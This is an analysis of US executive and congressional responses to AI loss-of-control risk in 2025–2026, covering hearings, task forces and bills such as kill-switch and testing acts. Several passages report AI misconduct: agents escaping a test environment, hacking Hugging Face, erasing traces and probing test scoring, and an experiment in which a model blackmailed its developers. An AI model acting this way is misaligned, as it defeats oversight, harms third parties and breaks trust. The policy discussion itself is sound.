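In the spring, officials were worried about people using AI to attack computers. Sacks had changed his mind about what one model could do, and he accepted that the hacking danger was real. But he disagreed when others began "treating this like some existential threat". He thought it was not one as long as everyone used the AI tools to strengthen their defences, and he had not changed his mind about whether AI might escape human control.

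The later measures go somewhat further:

| Step | Danger it addresses | Does it cover loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and bank meeting, April | People using AI to break into banks, hospitals and utilities | No |
| Early access to models, May | Whatever the government chooses to test for | Possibly |
| US–China incident channel, September | Serious AI incidents | Possibly, depending on what counts |
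| Accord with six companies, September | AI tools that hack in ways their makers didn't intend | Yes, in a limited form |
| Agreement on military decisions, November | Governments handing major military actions to AI | Only where humans choose to hand over control |
| Deadlines for the accord, December | AI systems that reach other systems unexpectedly | Yes, in a limited form |

The wording of the accord clearly reflects the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other organisations without any human telling them to. By the end of December, the companies are supposed to announce a plan for controls that "monitor the alignment of models", including in cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House's statement at length. Alignment, or getting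 AI systems to do what their developers intend, is the central concern of people who worry about losing control of AI. The word would have been surprising in a statement from this White House in early 2025, when Vance spoke in Paris.

Their use of the term is weak evidence of what officials believe, though, because the companies use it every day and may have supplied it. An official can want AI agents to stay out of other people's computers to prevent ordinary harm, without thinking that they might one day take over. The agreement with Xi concerns only what armed forces decide to delegate, and Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying, more broadly, that AI should remain "under human control", but there is no sign that Trump endorsed the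 phrase in that broader sense.

The two dangers point towards different policies. If the problem is foreign hackers with AI, America should build better AI faster and give it to defenders, which is roughly what the administration is doing. But if the problem is that nobody can control the most capable systems, building them faster makes it worse, and it is worth making concessions to get a rival to hold back. Officials could therefore grow more concerned about cyberattacks without moving any closer to the policies that people worried about extinction want.

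Clayton's task force may show whether their concern has widened. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early February 2027. It is also reviewing how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents. It is meant to improve the response under existing authorities, so it probably won't propose a new law. It could recommend that companies report only break-ins, which would fit the worries officials had in April. If it recommended that companies also report AI systems deceiving their developers or resisting shutdown, even when no outsider is harmed, that would be much better evidence that the administration takes loss of control seriously.

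## What has moved Congress since 2025, and what has it done?

A commerce secretary can restrict an AI company by signing one letter, but passing a law takes majorities in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Members of Congress from both parties have been asking about loss of control of AI since the summer of 2025. By early December 2026 they had written many bills about advanced AI, but Congress had not passed a law on testing or controlling it.

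### The China committee hears about a second race

In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. One witness was Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told members that America was in two races. One was commercial and military, and he wanted America to win it by deregulating and getting AI to its armed forces faster. The other was a race to build superintelligence, which he thought nobody could win. He thought America should be open to a narrow dialogue with Beijing about it, and perhaps a treaty, if each side could check what the other was doing.

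A Republican could accept all of this without sounding soft on China or pro-regulation, which may help explain how committee members responded. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude blackmailed its developers, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about the risks of AI systems doing AI research. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent superintelligence that the world would have to contain.

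Tokuda also spoke of "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now", a line campaigners like to quote. She began the sentence by telling Beall that his testimony made this clear, so she was at least partly summarising what he had said.

Little followed directly from the hearing. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill requiring artificial general intelligence to share human values and obey human laws. But the bill he and the Republican chairman introduced around the same time would ban the federal government from using Chinese AI models. A month earlier, the House had voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws.

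### Nine days after Mythos

On 16 April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min. Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Hodan Omaar works, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He still wanted serious government funding for AI safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work.

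Many members were worried about Mythos, but they also raised other concerns. One asked about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about AI-generated pornography, and a third about AI's energy use. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible safeguards before "the house is on fire".

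Members at the roundtable had a real model to worry about, unlike at the 2025 hearing, but the roundtable didn't produce a bill for them to vote on. The rest of Congress was busy that day with surveillance powers, the war with Iran and funding for the Department of Homeland Security.

### A break-in, a resignation and an essay

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment where their hacking skills were being tested, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. They also tried to erase their traces, according to NDTV Profit. METR, a non-profit that studies advanced models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and their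 main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry. In a post that went viral, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said AI could "kill us all in a decade". He suggested a pause in development as a possible solution.

Several members of Congress reacted the next day. Bernie Sanders invited senators to a private briefing. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the break-in. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on a talk show,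 "This is scary stuff."

Some of Trump's allies suspected an organised campaign. According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Cruz and David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and give money to liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group supporting Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. A campaign could have helped his post spread, but that has no bearing on whether he was right about the danger.

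On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking for government regulation and urging companies to slow the most advanced work so that researchers could better understand the threats. Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed, and so did Demis Hassabis.

They agreed on less than this might suggest. Three days later, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace themselves safely without regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Yet Reuters had reported the previous week that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, so a member of Congress could reasonably have been unsure what the industry wanted.

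### An hour with Geoffrey Hinton

Sanders held his briefing on 16 September. In his letter, seen by Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, he cited Coxon's post and said Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions". The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the break-in. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) notes that no AI company was due to speak. None of the three speakers was there to argue against worrying, so the senators didn't hear the kind of disagreement that Schumer had arranged for his "doomsday" forum in 2023.

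Hinton said lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. He called the break-in a "little Chernobyl" and warned that AI was now designing better AI. Around that time, Sanders said he sensed growing urgency among members of Congress, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*.

It is unclear who heard this. Sanders described the briefing as bipartisan, but *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (Fourlis, 2026), citing NBC News, reports that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there. If so, the briefing mostly reached senators whose party already favoured stricter rules. Kennedy didn't need persuading either. Hours before the briefing, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that he would ask the Senate to pass his own AI safety bill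 that day.

In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object to private sessions in general. They argue that Schumer's nine closed forums contributed to the failure of the bills that followed, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need for them. Schumer blames Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Public hearings haven't done obviously better. In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, Krishnan (2026) reports that several senators at Hawley's public hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September supported more public reporting of incidents, but that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

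### The bills of 2026

By mid-September, members had introduced or announced at least seven proposals on dangerous AI. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describe most of them.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Require safety frameworks and audits, let the commerce secretary suspend development if a catastrophe is imminent, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
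| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Make developers keep a way to shut down powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown |
| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (R) | Require a kill switch that the company controls |
| Testing bill, text unpublished | Amy Klobuchar (D), John Thune (R), Ted Cruz (R) | Make developers work with government experts to test for catastrophic risks, such as AI-enabled nuclear or biological threats |
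| Energy Department testing bill | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Set up a federal programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Have the federal standards institute write guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents |
| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development temporarily |

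Five of the seven bills had sponsors from both parties, and only the ban had no Republican sponsor. But the sponsors had not agreed on a single approach.

A kill switch probably appeals to people partly because it is easy to explain, but it helps only if someone knows that the system has gone wrong. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face of 11 to 13 July. A switch under the company's control would have been no use for that week. The Lieu and Moran version also lets the department order a shutdown, but the department too would have had to find out whose agents they were.

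A different problem with the proposed ban is its broad definition of superintelligence. According to a summary, the term covers systems that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the government. Most researchers would use "general intelligence" for a system that only matches humans. The ban might therefore cover systems that companies expect to build quite soon, which makes it more useful to people who are very worried but harder for anyone else to support.

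### Why didn't any of them pass before the election?

The simplest obstacle was time. When Congress returned on 14 September, the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign for the midterms. The Senate had more time but wasn't much closer to a law. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. By the 15th, Senate Majority Leader Thune was saying only that they would see "if it gets any traction". Kennedy told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill before the midterms would be "impossible".

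AI regulation was also a low priority. Republican senators met for their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's resignation and three days after Amodei's essay. Several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed acting quickly. He thought the industry's fears about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and warned that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He also ruled out a moratorium on AI development.

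The race with China is a much weaker reason to oppose testing or a kill switch than to oppose a moratorium, which only one of the seven proposals included. Johnson's objection to haste is stronger, because few members know much about AI, and a law written in four days could easily define the technology badly or burden companies that pose no danger.

Johnson also used the executives' appeal to argue against government intervention. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said, adding that they didn't need the government to tell them to. This misses the difficulty each company faces if it slows down and its rivals don't. But when the heads of the largest AI companies publicly agree to go slower, a politician who dislikes regulation can treat the problem as solved.

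Kennedy tried to get around the calendar by asking for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill at once unless somebody objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected because he wanted Congress to understand the technology first and worried that a broad rule could apply to search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports this as the Senate blocking the bill, but one senator's objection is enough to defeat such a request, so we can't tell how the others would have voted.

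Paul took the danger seriously enough to propose a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would delay action further. What happened with Schumer's forums supports Kennedy's view. Paul's concern about scope may still be fair, depending on how precisely the bill defines an advanced model.

Party leaders couldn't easily break the deadlock because neither party had a common position. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) described lawmakers as "all over the map", even within their own parties. Among Republicans, Luna wanted the special session that Johnson was warning against. Hawley wanted strict liability for AI companies. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax but thought the industry should write the first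 rules.

Democrats disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI and whether federal law should override state laws. Sanders wanted a ban, while others preferred safety reviews or mandatory reports of catastrophic risks. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, cited Trahan's work on the Frontier Act as an example of Democrats' work, but some of his members disliked the bill because it would override state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding them with a weak federal standard. A supporter of strict rules might therefore have voted against the Frontier Act to protect stricter rules in California.

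### After the election

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if they all supported the same bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

In the lame-duck session, the AI measures that moved fastest had little to do with loss of control. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from the effects of data centres (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Members of both parties also wanted the annual defence bill to include tighter limits on chip sales to China. A scandal over Huang's relationship with a woman whom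 US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence added momentum to that effort.

Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions. Johnson's support is consistent with his position in September, because limits on chips for China protect the American lead without restricting American AI developers. The agreement between the two also suggests that AI policy can win bipartisan support in Congress when the danger is a foreign rival.

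The bills on dangerous AI became much stricter that winter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them, all of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research that AI systems carry out.
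- The MONITOR Act, from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model.
- Trahan's revised Frontier Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. But the shift seems to have reduced Republican support. Obernolte, who co-wrote the original Frontier Act, hadn't signed on to the new version by early December, though Trahan said they were still talking. Maloy was the only Republican on any of the three. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar partisan gap among state legislators over formal regulation.

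Even the strictest bill, the SAFE AI Act, might be too slow for people who agree with Hinton. It would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If it became law on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets, those provisions would apply from July 2028, almost ten months after Hinton's year ends.

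Democrats also have to decide who will write a law. Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. On 1 December, Schumer beat Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee of both chambers, in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. Schumer hasn't said what he thinks of a joint committee.

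Starting an investigation will be easier than passing a law, because a committee doesn't need Trump's signature to issue a subpoena. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts questions about how companies test models before release. However, the latest promises tracked in Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) concern other subjects, such as Nvidia, government surveillance and Google's treatment of schools.

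Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March 2026 framework, which asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs and respect intellectual property, among other things. Following his advice could produce a law that Trump would sign, but it might do nothing about loss of control over AI.

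### Which event moved Congress?

The events of the summer were so close together that most of what Congress did in September could have been a response to several of them. Their order at least rules some explanations out:

| Event | What followed soon after | What it can't explain, because it came earlier |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in, public from 16 July | The Frontier and Kill Switch Acts (both 23 July), the Stop Rogue AI Act, letters to OpenAI | The 2025 hearing and the April roundtable |
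| Coxon's resignation, 8 September | Sanders's invitation, calls for a special session and a new agency | The plan for a superintelligence ban (3 September), talks among House Democrats about an AI committee |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Schumer's demand for a classified briefing on AI (14 September) | The proposals of 9 September |
| Sanders's briefing, 16 September | Hawley's hearing (30 September) | Kennedy's bill |

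The break-in could have contributed to nearly everything Congress did that autumn. Blumenthal asked about it in his letter, and Gottheimer and Lawler cited it to justify their bill. But it can't fully explain the two bills from 23 July, which appeared a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A bill that sets up a new under secretary and a system of licensed auditors usually takes longer than that to write. The sponsors had probably been preparing for some time, which fits Kingdon's account of proposals that are ready when a window opens.

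Coxon's resignation is the most plausible trigger for the burst of activity on 9 September, because it happened the day before and Sanders mentioned it in his letter. But what Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that day was about the break-in, not Coxon. Members were also about to return to Washington with an election eight weeks away, so they had other reasons to make announcements that week.

The events probably also made each other more persuasive. Coxon's warning might have sounded like science fiction in June, but by September OpenAI's agents had done something most people would have thought far-fetched. Suppose 10 members would have proposed something after the break-in alone and 5 after the resignation alone, but 40 did after both. The resignation then accounts for 5 members if we count it first and 30 if we count it after the break-in. Both figures are correct, so we couldn't assign the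 resignation a single share of the credit even with perfect information about these members.

Everyone in Congress heard about the break-in, the resignation and the essay at about the same time, so there is no comparison group for those three. Only some senators attended the briefing, but they chose whether to go, so the senators who stayed away are a poor comparison group.

The careers of individual members suggest a slower process. Lieu signed the extinction statement in 2023 and introduced the Kill Switch Act three years later. Moran asked about AI doing AI research at the 2025 hearing, co-wrote the Kill Switch Act and now helps lead a new House caucus on AI safety. Khanna asked about independent checks on AI in 2025 and called for a federal agency in 2026. The incidents may mainly have given already interested members a reason to act and an audience, much as Zelizer's briefings mostly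 moved legislators who already leaned towards a bill. Luna and Kennedy may be exceptions, but it isn't clear what they thought before the summer.

### How far have members gone?

Most of the members named here fit somewhere on the five levels of recognition.

| Level | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | Mike Johnson | Knows of the extinction warnings and thinks they are overstated |
| Persuaded | Unknown | Nobody has published a confidential survey of Congress on loss of control |
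| Saying so in public | Dusty Johnson, Jill Tokuda | Statements at the 2025 hearing |
| Giving it priority | Bernie Sanders, Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Repeated work on the issue over months or years |
| Acting | Josh Hawley, John Kennedy, Lori Trahan | An investigation, a request to pass a bill, two versions of a major bill |

Cruz's view is harder to determine. Within about a week, he called the danger scary, worked on the testing bill and spread doubts about Coxon. He may think that AI could help terrorists build a biological weapon but regard talk of extinction as a campaign. If so, Klobuchar's bill would suit him well, because it concentrates on nuclear and biological threats. Crane's question about destruction is also ambiguous, since a member may ask about a danger to hear an expert deny it.

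Paul used his powers as a senator and proposed a committee on superintelligence, which is more than most of his colleagues have done. But the effect was to stop a safety bill, so counting him as someone who has acted on AI risk would be accurate but misleading.

The new House caucus is the clearest sign that recognition of AI risk is becoming shared. Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, lead it with Moran, and it plans to help Congress respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions. More than two dozen members, about 6% of the House, had joined by the end of November. That is close to the 7% of British MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement by May. Joining takes little effort and doesn't commit members to supporting any bill, but it lets those who are worried about AI see which colleagues are too.
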